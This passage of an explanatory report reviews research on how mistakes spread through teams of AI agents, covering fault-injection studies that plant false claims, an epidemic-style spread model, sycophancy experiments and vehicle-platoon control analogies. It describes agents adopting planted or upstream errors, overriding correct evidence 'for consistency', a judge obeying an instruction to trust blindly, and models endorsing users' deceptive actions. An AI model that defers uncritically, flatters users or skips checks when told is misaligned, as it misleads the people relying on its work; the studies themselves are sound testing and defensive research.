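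These figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give agents harder work. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code's default setting at the time required approval of every action, so some people may simply have changed it to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. The median turn lasted only 45 seconds, which is much easier to monitor than six agents working for 20 minutes each. To test selective attention, researchers could plant errors in experienced users' own projects and compare how many the users catch with and without step-by-step approval.

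Selective attention also depends on the leader being able to recognise problems. An experienced leader may notice when an agent deletes the wrong folder or drifts from its task. But if the leader in the aircraft-manufacturer example had asked to see a plan first, the plan would have included a paragraph explaining the rise in costs, and she would probably have approved it because she believed that costs had risen.

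## What becomes of a mistake planted at the start of an agent pipeline?

A leader who believes her own wrong figure is unlikely to catch it in a plan or a finished report, so the mistake usually stops only if one of her agents rejects it. Fault-injection studies test whether agents do this by planting a false statement and tracking what happens to it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in six software frameworks for building teams of agents.

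Xie and colleagues tested teams of three or four agents, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. They wrote a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source and put it in the instructions of the entry agent, which acts first. They then measured adoption, which occurs when a downstream agent uses a false claim from upstream as a premise of its own work. They counted an agent as an adopter if it repeated the notice or relied on it, but not if it explicitly rejected it.

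In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, average adoption was 89.2%. These figures include the entry agent, which had the notice in its instructions and little reason to doubt it. If LangChain's entry agent always adopted the notice, the other three did so about 86% of the time. A reviewer or quality-assurance agent on the team did not reliably stop the notice.

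Adoption of the notice depended heavily on where it entered. In CrewAI and LangGraph, an orchestrator acts as the hub for a set of workers. Adoption reached 100% in both frameworks when the notice entered at the hub, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it entered at a worker. A leader's order normally enters at the hub, so the 100% figure is the relevant one for her.

The lower figures may exaggerate how well a hub filters what its workers send it. In a team of four, one worker adopting the notice would already make the figure 25%. So in many runs the worker given the notice can't have adopted it, unless Xie and colleagues counted differently here. Some of these workers may never have had a turn, because LangGraph's hub chooses which worker acts next.

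Xie and colleagues also measured how much wrong work builds up before somebody intervenes. When the intervention came at step 2, the agents had produced an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, or rounds of work containing the error. The average rose to 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The count stops at the intervention, so it measures how much there is to undo, not whether the correction works.

Their remedy is a layer of software that splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends contradicted ones back for a rewrite. Depending on how much it checked, the layer kept a planted claim out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs. Asking each agent to review its own message did so in only 32%. When the layer flagged false claims but didn't block them, the success rate fell to 3%. These tests used claims that an attacker might plant, so the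 rates may differ for honest mistakes. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 21,000 for the lightest.

### Repeating a mistake without believing it

An agent can mention a false claim without accepting it. Rodrigues gave the booking agent in a three-agent travel team the wrong destination. When the agents could read all of one another's messages, a measure of false statements rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and he concluded that the error had spread. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew that finding because the measure had also counted agents' reports of a teammate's error.

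Rodrigues then had three language models from different companies sort the statements again, separating what an agent asserted from what it reported as somebody else's claim. The booking agent's two teammates had written 50 of the messages. None asserted the wrong destination, and 49 reported it as another agent's or source's claim, for example by pointing out that the booking record and the task named different cities. With agents built on a Llama model, 2 of 40 messages asserted it. No human has checked these labels yet. The prompts had asked agents to flag conflicts, but when he removed those requests in new trials, the agents still reported the conflict.

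Newer models did well in the same test. When the agents were Claude Opus 5.5, letting them read one another's messages cut the rate of asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018.

Xie and colleagues excluded mentions that rejected the notice, but an agent that neutrally passed it on as a colleague's information could still have counted as an adopter. The two studies probably differ more in what the other agents knew. The travel agents' own task named the right city, so they could see the conflict. An agent that hears about a new data source may have nothing to check the notice against.

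*SSCBench* (2026), a study of fault-injection tests on agents that use tools, suggests that whether an agent adopts a planted claim depends heavily on when it sees evidence against it. Across 101 runs, that evidence reached the agent before it first used the claim in only 17, afterwards in 27, and never in 57. By a strict count, agents adopted the claim in 6 of 13 runs where the evidence came in time and in 16 of 16 where it came late. A high adoption rate may therefore mean either that agents ignored contrary evidence or that they had none before they used the claim.

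### A model of how an error spreads

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those for epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the error at round *t*. The model has two main numbers. β is the chance that one contact with an adopter's output leads an agent to adopt the error. δ is the chance that an adopter drops it during a round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking an outside source. The probability in the next round is

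*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

where the product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that keep the error, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of adopting the error in that round. If it reads four adopters, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, so a team can spread an error quickly even when no single message is very persuasive.

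While adoption is still rare, these chances roughly add up, and the error grows if

β × ρ(*A*) > δ

Here *A* is a grid of zeros and ones that records which agents read which others. Its spectral radius, ρ(*A*), is the factor by which the number of routes a message can take grows per step, averaged over many steps. If five agents all read one another, a message can go to four others at every step, so the spectral radius is 4. If a hub exchanges messages with four workers, a message has four ways out of the hub but only one way back, so the number of routes quadruples every two steps and the spectral radius is 2.

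To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. β × ρ(*A*) was far above the threshold in both layouts, at 1.34 for the hub and its workers (β = 0.67, δ = 0) and 1.48 for the fully connected group (β = 0.37, δ = 0.025).

With δ this low, almost any team whose agents read one another's work would meet the condition for growth. In the fully connected group, the error would start to fade only if β fell below about 0.6%. But agents have no reason to correct a random codeword, which isn't true or false, so δ may be higher for real mistakes. Xie and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and don't claim that it predicts risk accurately.

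### Coverage without amplification

A one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it, can never cross the threshold, however readily the agents adopt errors. A message in a five-agent chain has nowhere left to go after four steps, so the spectral radius ρ(*A*) is zero and β × ρ(*A*) cannot exceed δ. But when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a five-agent chain, β was 0.92 and the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

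The threshold concerns amplification, while the 92% measures coverage, the share of agents that have adopted the error. In this model, amplification means that adoption reinforces itself, as when an agent convinces another agent, whose next message strengthens the first one's belief. Amplification requires a loop, but an error can still reach the end of a one-way chain without it.

If each handoff passes the error on with probability 0.92, the chance that it survives five handoffs is 0.92⁵, or 66%. This falls to 43% after ten handoffs and 19% after 20. These figures assume a single pass. If the agents work in repeated rounds, each agent may be exposed to the error again, and an agent exposed twice, with a 0.92 probability of adopting the error each time, has a 99% chance of adopting it.

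A single pass through four agents gives an average coverage of (1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³)/4, or 88.6%. This is close to the 89.2% that Xie and colleagues measured for the outdated notice in LangChain, but the match may be partly luck. The LangChain agents could read all the earlier output, and the notice had a meaning, unlike the codeword. The fitting procedure also started with adoption spread evenly over all five agents instead of concentrated in the first, so 0.92 is only a rough guide to a single handoff.

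The same distinction matters when one leader instructs many agents directly. If she sends an order to 50 agents that don't reply or talk to one another, there are no loops and the spectral radius is again zero. But at β = 0.92, her mistake would still reach about 46 of them. A leader who relied on the threshold alone would wrongly conclude that this arrangement was safe.

Vehicle platoons have a similar problem, since each car in a line can return to a steady speed while disturbances grow from one car to the next. For a one-way chain, the spectral radius likewise describes how errors develop over time, not how they change along the chain. But a swing in speed can get larger at each car, whereas an agent either adopts an error or doesn't, and the probability of adoption can't rise above 1. The amount of work that depends on the error can still grow along a chain of agents.

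A single β also hides a lot of variation. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate effects for each exchange, depending on whether the sender was right, because an agent may pass on a wrong answer, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) likewise measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines the results to predict what the whole system will do.

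Ganguly and colleagues' method needs the text of the finished exchange, so it can flag a suspicious result but can't warn a leader in advance. In four-agent chains built on small Qwen models, tracking risk along the whole chain only slightly raised the method's average score for telling wrong final answers from right ones, from 0.631 to 0.655, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Chains in which errors seem to shrink

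Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found what looks like the opposite of Xie and colleagues' result. They studied errors that the models made themselves, in 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

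In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The two handoffs together multiplied the score by 0.64, or by about 0.8 each. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. If the agents had mainly replaced false claims with true ones, accuracy should have risen. An agent working alone scored 0.792 for accuracy, so by this measure the two extra agents made the answer slightly worse.

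To calculate the hallucination score, Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into single claims, compared the claims with a set of reference facts, and averaged the results. The comparison relied partly on similarity in meaning and partly on a language model's judgment, so the score isn't the share of claims that are false. An agent can therefore lower it by deleting doubtful claims or making them vaguer. Similarity is also a weak test for numbers, because a sentence that gives a company's costs as $71.2 billion closely resembles one that gives them as $63.1 billion.

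Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of handoffs |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Still false | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed into something else | 1.6% |

Correction was the most common outcome, so deletion alone doesn't explain the improvement. But more than a quarter of the claims stayed false or got worse at a handoff, and the last agents also lost some true material.

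The order of the models also complicates the result. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 must have always written first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B third. The fall in the score could therefore reflect the change of model as well as revision. Jamshidi and colleagues tested other orders separately. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it wrote first. Revision probably does lower the score, but by less than the headline figures suggest. The chains that ended with GPT-5.3 also had the highest factual accuracy, even though their hallucination scores were the worst.

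The two studies are easier to reconcile given that Xie and colleagues followed one false claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over every claim in an answer. If an answer contains eight false claims and later agents fix four, the average improves a lot, but the leader's mistake may be among the four that remain. The agents in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains were also much better able to correct mistakes, because language models learn about photosynthesis in training but can't know from training whether a particular company has moved its data.

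*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) gives a clearer example of an influence that fades. One agent read slanted public comments, which shifted its judgment of a case. When later agents didn't see the comments, the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs, with each handoff keeping about 68% of it. More of the shift lasted when every agent saw the comments. All the agents had the same underlying evidence, which probably pulled their judgments back.

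### When the first agent gets it wrong

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, recorded every step of a three-agent pipeline to find where failures began. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor worked through the question given the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of three models on 673 questions and reports that the vast majority of failures the pipeline never fixed began with the planner.

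How often the planner was wrong depended heavily on the model and the task:

| Planner | Programming questions | Exam questions | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.79% | 7.35% | 15.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.94% | 13.43% | 22.03% |
| GPT-4o | 11.02% | 40.49% | 28.62% |

Later agents often corrected a wrong first answer. On the exam questions, GPT-4o gave 213 wrong first answers across two pipelines, but only 84 final answers were wrong, so the later agents must have corrected at least 129 (61%). The pipeline that followed GPT-4o with Claude and Gemini ended with 24 wrong answers, compared with 60 when GPT-4o filled all three roles. The later agents could correct mistakes because they had the question itself and didn't depend on the planner's account of it.

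Barrak's method also tends to attribute errors to the planner. If all three agents give a wrong answer, it counts the planner as the origin, even if the other two would have missed the question on their own. This seems to have happened often with Gemini. Working alone, Gemini got 15.5% of the logic questions wrong. As a planner it got 15.2% wrong, and a pipeline of three Geminis got 14.8% wrong. Many of these questions were probably hard for Gemini, and the first answer may have had little influence on the later ones.

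Some failures come from the handoff between agents rather than the content. When Barrak had the agents pass on their answers in a checked, consistent format, a pipeline of three Claudes went from 61% to 98% correct on the programming questions, but barely changed on the logic questions.

In longer tasks, more steps can pass between a mistake and its discovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first symptom. An agent that misread something it had observed tended to carry the mistake further than one that had invented a fact. In a system called CaptainAgent, 20% of the failures began when the manager agent gave the group the wrong task, much as a human leader might set a wrong goal.

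*ClawArena-Team* (2026), which tested recent models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, found that when facts changed, manager agents often failed to carry the update into later rounds of work. An outdated notice like the one Xie and colleagues planted could therefore arise even after a team's leader had sent the right information.

### Has anyone tested a person's mistake?

Researchers plant errors so they know exactly what is wrong and where it entered, and can follow one claim through a pipeline. But the planted claim may not resemble the mistakes people make. Other researchers study errors that models make on their own, which are more natural but harder to trace.

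| Study | Who made the error | Where it first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Researchers | The entry agent's instructions |
| Rodrigues | Researchers | One worker's instructions |
| Singh and Pawar | Researchers | The first agent's output |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models | An agent's answer |
| Barrak | The models | Mostly the planner's answer |
| Ganguly and colleagues | The models | An agent's answer |

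None of these studies used a mistaken order from a person. The studies by Xie and colleagues and by Rodrigues come closest, because they put the error in an agent's instructions, where a leader's mistake would also be. Rodrigues's results suggest that this position matters. The booking agent, which had the wrong destination in its instructions, asserted it in 96% of its messages when it worked without messages from the other agents and in 80% when it could read them. Its teammates received the same wrong destination in a message from another agent and never asserted it. Part of the difference arose because the booking agent was told to repeat its details in every update. But a leader's mistake has the same advantage, since agents are supposed to follow her instructions.

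*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) uses a simulated user instead of a planted claim. In one type of failure, the user describes a device imprecisely and the agent accepts the description, even though it has a tool to check the device. In other cases, the user lets an agent's wrong assumption stand. A busy leader might do either, but the study covers how an agent deals with a user, not how the mistake then passes down a chain.

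Most of the planted errors are false premises, such as a wrong figure or city. We can learn little from them about a wrong goal or a missing constraint, where there may be no single false sentence to trace. An experiment with no person at the top also can't show whether an agent would have asked the leader about a strange order, or whether the question would have led her to notice her mistake.

A leader's mistake may last longer than an agent's. Jamshidi and colleagues model each agent's hallucination score as a fraction *a* of the previous agent's score plus an amount *b* that comes from the original prompt. If *a* is below 1, the effect of the first agent's own errors fades, but every agent reads the prompt, so *b* is added each time and the score settles at *b*/(1 − *a*) instead of zero. Deviations in a platoon build up to a fixed limit in a similar way when each follower adds its own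 error. Jamshidi and colleagues meant *b* to represent an unclear prompt and didn't measure it for prompts that contained a mistake, so the longer-lasting effect of a leader's mistake is only a prediction.

A direct test would be to collect real instructions containing human mistakes and run each one through the same agents twice, once as written and once with the mistake corrected. Barrak's results show that without the corrected run, researchers couldn't tell a failure caused by the mistake from one that would have happened anyway.

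## Why do agents accept mistakes they could have caught?

An agent may repeat another agent's mistake even when it has the evidence to correct it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens at a single handoff. An upstream agent answered a question and sent its reasoning and answer to a second agent, the receiver. The receiver also had the evidence needed to answer the question, such as the relevant passages or a description of the database, and it gave the final answer.

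Gong and colleagues kept the question and the evidence the same and varied only the message. The receiver saw the original message, an empty placeholder, or a rewritten message that reached a different conclusion. They used 750 questions from five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), including BIRD, which asks for database queries, and HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several passages. They tested five models as the receiver. In the main experiment, the small model GPT-4o mini wrote the messages, and the researchers did not plant any of its mistakes.

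Each receiver first answered every question three times without a message. Gong and colleagues counted a question as solvable if the receiver got it right at least twice, which gave 2,667 solvable cases across the five models. With the message, the receivers got 297 (11.1%) of these wrong. The highest error rate was 32%, for the model Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

The 11.1% understates the danger of a wrong message, because many of the messages were right. As a receiver on BIRD, GPT-4o mini solved 58 questions alone but got 12 of them (21%) wrong when it saw the messages. Only 17 of the 58 came with a wrong message, and it got 11 of those wrong. The sample is small, but 11 in 17 is the more relevant figure for the leader, because an error of hers is always a wrong message.

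The receivers mostly copied the mistake. In 77 of 82 cases (94%) that Gong and colleagues checked, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the upstream agent. If the message had only confused the receivers, their wrong answers would have varied. Even with just five plausible wrong answers per question, the two agents' wrong answers would match by chance only about 20% of the time.

On the HotpotQA questions that the upstream agent had answered correctly, receivers' accuracy was 96% with the original message, 91% with no message, and 57% with a message rewritten to argue for a wrong answer. In a stricter test, Gong and colleagues changed only the final answer and at most one sentence of the reasoning. On a benchmark based on MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, this made GPT-4o mini lose 12 of 48 correct answers. On BIRD, three receivers together lost only 1 of 113, so the final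 answer alone has little effect on some tasks.

### Simpler explanations

Perhaps the receiver defers to a teammate. Gong and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA questions that the receiver could solve alone and the upstream agent had got wrong. They sent the same wrong message with different descriptions and counted how many correct answers the receiver lost:

| Description of the message | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
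|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 0 of 70 |
| From a teammate | 17 of 64 | 10 of 64 | 3 of 70 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 3 of 70 |
| No source given | 18 of 64 | 10 of 64 | 6 of 70 |
| From a teammate, but the evidence takes precedence | 16 of 64 | 7 of 64 | 4 of 70 |

The description made no significant difference for any of the three models. An "unverified tool" misled them about as often as a teammate did.

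Receivers might also accept a message because they read it before forming their own view. Gong and colleagues therefore had receivers answer from the evidence alone before seeing the message. Wrong messages still did harm, although correct ones helped.

Models sometimes change a correct answer just because they are asked to look again. To control for this, Gong and colleagues told two groups to review their answer, but showed one the upstream agent's message and the other a placeholder. They used 400 HotpotQA questions and compared the groups on the ones the upstream agent had got wrong. GPT-4o mini got 34 of these right with the placeholder but wrong with the real message, and only 5 right with the real message but wrong with the placeholder.

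Automatic scoring could also exaggerate the harm if the message changed only the format of an answer. Reading yes-or-no answers more leniently reduced the override rate but didn't eliminate it. In the teammate condition of the labelling test, 45 of 51 lost answers matched the upstream agent's wrong answer exactly, which is hard to explain as a formatting problem.

### Why warnings and first answers don't help

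Gong and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 to reason step by step, then examined 60 cases in which the models followed a wrong message over the evidence. In nearly all of them, the model cited the relevant evidence before following the message anyway. An instruction to put the evidence first may not prevent such errors, because it would help a model that had ignored the evidence.

One question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, was from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2's output included both facts and the remark that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but it also answered Wang "for consistency".

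A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so Gong and colleagues can't tell from these records whether the receiver drops its own reasoning or weighs both sides and gives the message too much weight. Either would explain why having the receiver answer first offers little protection, since it can revise that answer as easily as it can set aside a passage. BIRD produced the highest override rate even though its instructions warned the receiver that the draft might be wrong and asked it to correct the draft if necessary.

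Gong and colleagues found that receivers recovered more correct answers when a warning named the wrong answer and quoted the evidence against it than when the warning was general. A warning about an invented error didn't help. However, someone has to find the mistake before they can write such a specific warning.

Step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the override rate for three models on HotpotQA, and it raised GPT-5.4's from 15% to 32%. It worked much better against conflicts that the researchers had planted, where it cut DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 45% to 9%. A defence that catches planted errors may therefore miss the ones agents actually make.

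### When does it pay to discard a message?

When the receivers had their own evidence, the messages changed their average accuracy by −0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, because the help and the harm almost cancelled out. The receivers evidently couldn't ignore the messages reliably, since in theory extra information can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it.

Discarding messages can keep an agent from accepting mistakes, but it can also remove correct information. Discarding wrong messages raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 10.9 points on BIRD and 1.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, another benchmark that requires combining facts from several passages. Discarding correct messages lowered it by 20.7 points on BIRD and 25.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. A system should therefore discard only messages that are probably wrong, which requires an error detector.

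The detector's precision is the share of the messages it flags that really are wrong. Call this *p*. If discarding a wrong message gains *g* points and discarding a correct one costs *c*, discarding flagged messages pays when

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which means that *p* must be greater than *c*/(*c* + *g*). On BIRD, the break-even precision is 20.7/(20.7 + 10.9), or about 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it is 25.4/(25.4 + 1.7), or about 94%.

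The second figure is so high because GPT-4o mini could seldom answer those questions without help, so removing a wrong message rarely led it to the right answer. The upstream agent was also wrong on only 16 of the 120 questions. A detector that caught all 16 errors could raise only one false alarm among the 104 correct messages and still reach the second figure, since 94% of its alarms would be correct with one false alarm (16/17) and 89% with two (16/18).

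Gong and colleagues tried this with a real detector, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. On BIRD, its precision was 91.8%, and discarding the messages it flagged raised accuracy from 40% to 46%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its precision was 35%, and the same step lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 73.0%. The differences are small for samples of this size, but both are in the direction expected from the break-even figures.

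A message that ends in a wrong answer can still be worth keeping. On MuSiQue questions, wrong messages from Kimi K2.6 lowered the receiver's accuracy by 22.8 points on questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on the rest. Most of the messages that helped contained the right answer somewhere in their reasoning.

An agent can't discard a leader's order as easily as a colleague's draft, because without the order it has no task. It could still set aside a single figure in the order and look it up. It loses little by doing this if it can find the figure itself, but a lot if the leader was the only source.

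### Do stronger models resist better?

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a review of research on agent failures, highlights a result suggesting that a stronger model can cope worse with a fault. Under a fault called "blind trust", a system using GPT-5 still completed 6.3% of the tasks it normally completes, while one using the weaker DeepSeek-V3 still completed 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones.

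In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 kinds of fault in three multi-agent systems. In one of these systems, Table-Critic, one agent answers questions about tables and a judge agent checks the answers. Jia and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to tell it to trust the first agent unconditionally, then put errors in the first agent's reasoning. Of about 348 questions that Table-Critic normally got right with GPT-5, it still got 22 right. With DeepSeek-V3, which often disobeyed the instruction to trust the first agent, it still got 221 of 313 right.

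The test therefore measures whether a judge obeys an order not to check, rather than whether it can recognise a mistake. In the other two systems, both models scored 0%. When Jia and colleagues planted false statements in a team of software-writing agents without telling anyone to trust them, GPT-5 was more robust, scoring 45.3% to DeepSeek-V3's 23.3%. The blind-trust result supports a narrower practical lesson than Meiklejohn's summary suggests. A leader who writes "I've already checked these figures" may stop agents from making the check that would have caught her mistake, and a more obedient model is more likely to comply.

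Gong and colleagues found no simple link with model strength either. Kimi K2.6 lost only 3 of 70 answers to a teammate's wrong message in the labelling test, far fewer than GPT-4o mini, but it had the worst override rate on BIRD. A stronger receiver can probably solve more of the questions the upstream agent gets wrong, so it has more correct answers to lose. Stronger upstream agents made fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could still override the receiver's correct answer.

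Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, tested newer models on a related problem. A main agent had to collect facts from several colleagues and make a decision. In some runs, one colleague gave a plausible answer to the wrong question. For example, the main agent needed the result of a job candidate's background check for March and received the result for April. In other runs, one colleague didn't respond to the first request. The table gives the share of 1,000 tasks that four of the 13 models completed correctly:

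| Main agent | All colleagues reliable | One answers the wrong question | One misses the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 74.1% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6% | 14.5% | 89.3% |

Claude Opus 5 followed up on a colleague's wrong answer in 90.8% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6%. The two models were almost equally good with reliable colleagues, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed this difference. All four models coped well with a missing reply, which is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong one.

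In Huang and colleagues' task, unlike Gong and colleagues', the main agent didn't have the correct fact and had to ask for it again. But general warnings were just as weak. They told four models with downloadable weights that some of the other agents might be unreliable, and accuracy with one faulty agent changed by no more than 2.2 points. When they told models exactly which reply was wrong and what to ask for, four of the six they tested recovered most of their accuracy.

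### Is a person's false premise harder to reject?

Language models tend to go along with what their users believe, which researchers call sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested whether models are swayed by users in particular or by any claim they read. It took multiple-choice questions that four 2026 models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party, a credible source such as an expert, or a lookup tool.

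The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but credible sources influenced them far more than the user did. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The models followed the user about as often when they believed only an independent grader would see the answer as when they didn't, so trying to please the user doesn't seem to explain why they followed the user's claims.

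A leader's wording may therefore matter more than her position. Most models were almost as likely to follow a user who reported a tool's result as to follow the tool itself. If the leader in the aircraft-manufacturer example writes "the company filing gives $71.2 billion", her agents will probably trust the figure more than if she writes "I think it was $71.2 billion", even if she misread the filing. A planning agent could have the same effect by leaving out her "I think" when it writes the brief.

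Models that resist a user's mistakes can also resist correct information. In a test where half of the claims were correct and would have fixed a model's own mistake, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also adopted only 27% of claims from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Instructions that made models less sycophantic also made them less willing to accept good information. An agent that resists its leader's false figure might also resist her correction.

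Authority alone has some influence. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave four small, older models the answers of six simulated colleagues. When the colleagues were split, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the share of correct answers that the models abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. Agreement had a much larger effect. When all six colleagues gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7% with split colleagues. The questions they had first got wrong were probably harder, which may partly explain why the models were easier to mislead than to correct. If several agents have already adopted a leader's false figure, the next agent may take their agreement as confirmation.

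Gong and colleagues found no effect from labels, perhaps because their messages contained detailed reasoning. Qu and colleagues gave only answers, so the models had little to go on except titles and vote counts. Gong and colleagues also never described the message as coming from a user or a boss.

None of these experiments directly compares a human user with another AI agent, so the evidence that agents find a person's mistake harder to reject is indirect. Shapira and colleagues, for example, didn't attribute any claims to an AI colleague. In these experiments, researchers also asked the model the question that the false claim answered. In the aircraft-manufacturer example, nobody asks what the company's costs were, so the agents have even less reason to compare the leader's figure with what they know.

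Jia and colleagues tested other kinds of leader error by making users' requests vague or contradictory. The software-writing team then completed at most 13.7% of the tasks it could normally do. But in one of their examples, "Sort by revenue descending" became "Organize the data appropriately", and no model could recover the missing detail without asking.

The closest evidence on how agents respond to a leader's wrong goals is about personal conduct, not work. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users mentioned deception or manipulation. If models endorse work plans as readily, a leader will learn little when her agents tell her that her goal is sensible.

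## Should instructions be relayed down the chain or sent to every agent?

If agents tend to accept whatever their leader tells them, it matters whether the leader instructs only the first agent, which relays the message down the chain, or broadcasts it to all of them. Control engineers have worked out the tradeoffs between these two approaches for a line of vehicles, and experiments on language agents point to similar ones.

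### Adding the leader's speed

A car that keeps a constant distance and watches only the car ahead will always amplify some disturbances. Suppose the leader also sends its speed to every follower by radio, and each follower adds a third term to its control law:

acceleration = *kp* × (gap error) + *kv* × (speed difference) + *kl* × (leader's speed − own speed)

Let *E*₁ be the gap error in front of one follower and *E*₂ the gap error in front of the next. If you write out the law for both followers and subtract one from the other, the leader's speed cancels, because both followers received the same number. This leaves

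*s*²*E*₂ = (*kp* + *kv s*)(*E*₁ − *E*₂) − *kl s E*₂

and collecting the terms gives

*E*₂ / *E*₁ = (*kv s* + *kp*) / (*s*² + (*kv* + *kl*)*s* + *kp*)

This is the transfer function of a follower with a time gap, with *kl* in place of *kp h*. The gain is therefore at most 1 at every frequency when *kl*² + 2*kv kl* ≥ 2*kp*. If *kp* and *kv* are both 1, raising *kl* from 0 to 1 lowers the gain at 1 radian per second from 1.41 to 0.71.

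In *Stability and String Stability Analysis of Formation Control Architectures for Platooning*, Peters Rivas (2015) points out that the leader-speed term works like a time gap but doesn't widen the spacing in steady driving.

However, the steady gaps hide a difference in how the cars themselves move. If the leader swings back and forth at 1 radian per second, the tenth follower responds as follows:

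| Arrangement | Tenth follower's swing, compared with the leader's |
|---|---|
| Constant spacing, no broadcast | 32 times as wide |
| Time gap of 1 second, no broadcast | 3% as wide |
| Constant spacing, leader's speed broadcast | 73% as wide |

The leader's swing nearly vanishes by the tenth car when the cars keep a time gap. With the broadcast, the cars all swing together, so the gaps stay steady, but the last car in a very long line would still swing about 71% as far as the leader.

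### When the broadcast is wrong

If the radio overstates the leader's speed by 1 metre per second, each follower speeds up until its gap error cancels the false signal. It stops accelerating when *kp* × (gap error) + *kl* × 1 = 0, which is when the gap is 1 metre too short. Every gap closes by 1 metre, so the tenth car ends up 10 metres too far forward. If the desired gap is 3 metres, overstating the speed by 3 metres per second would make the cars touch.

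If only one follower receives the message incorrectly, only its gap stays short, and the gaps behind it return to the right length. Broadcasting therefore stops errors from growing as they move down the line, but it passes the leader's own error to every follower.

The followers can't find this error by comparing their radio messages, because the messages all agree. But each follower could notice that the cars around it are travelling 1 metre per second slower than the leader's reported speed. A follower needs evidence that didn't come from the same message to detect a common-mode error.

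An engineer can also make the followers rely less on the radio. The lasting gap error is *kl*/*kp* times the error in the broadcast speed, so a smaller *kl* reduces the harm. With *kp* = *kv* = 1, *kl* must be at least 0.73 to prevent amplification. Raising *kv* to 3 makes each car react more strongly to the one ahead, so a *kl* of 0.32 is enough, and the same false message shortens each gap by 32 centimetres. Delay in the engine or brakes limits how far an engineer can raise *kv*.

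### What to send, and who passes it on

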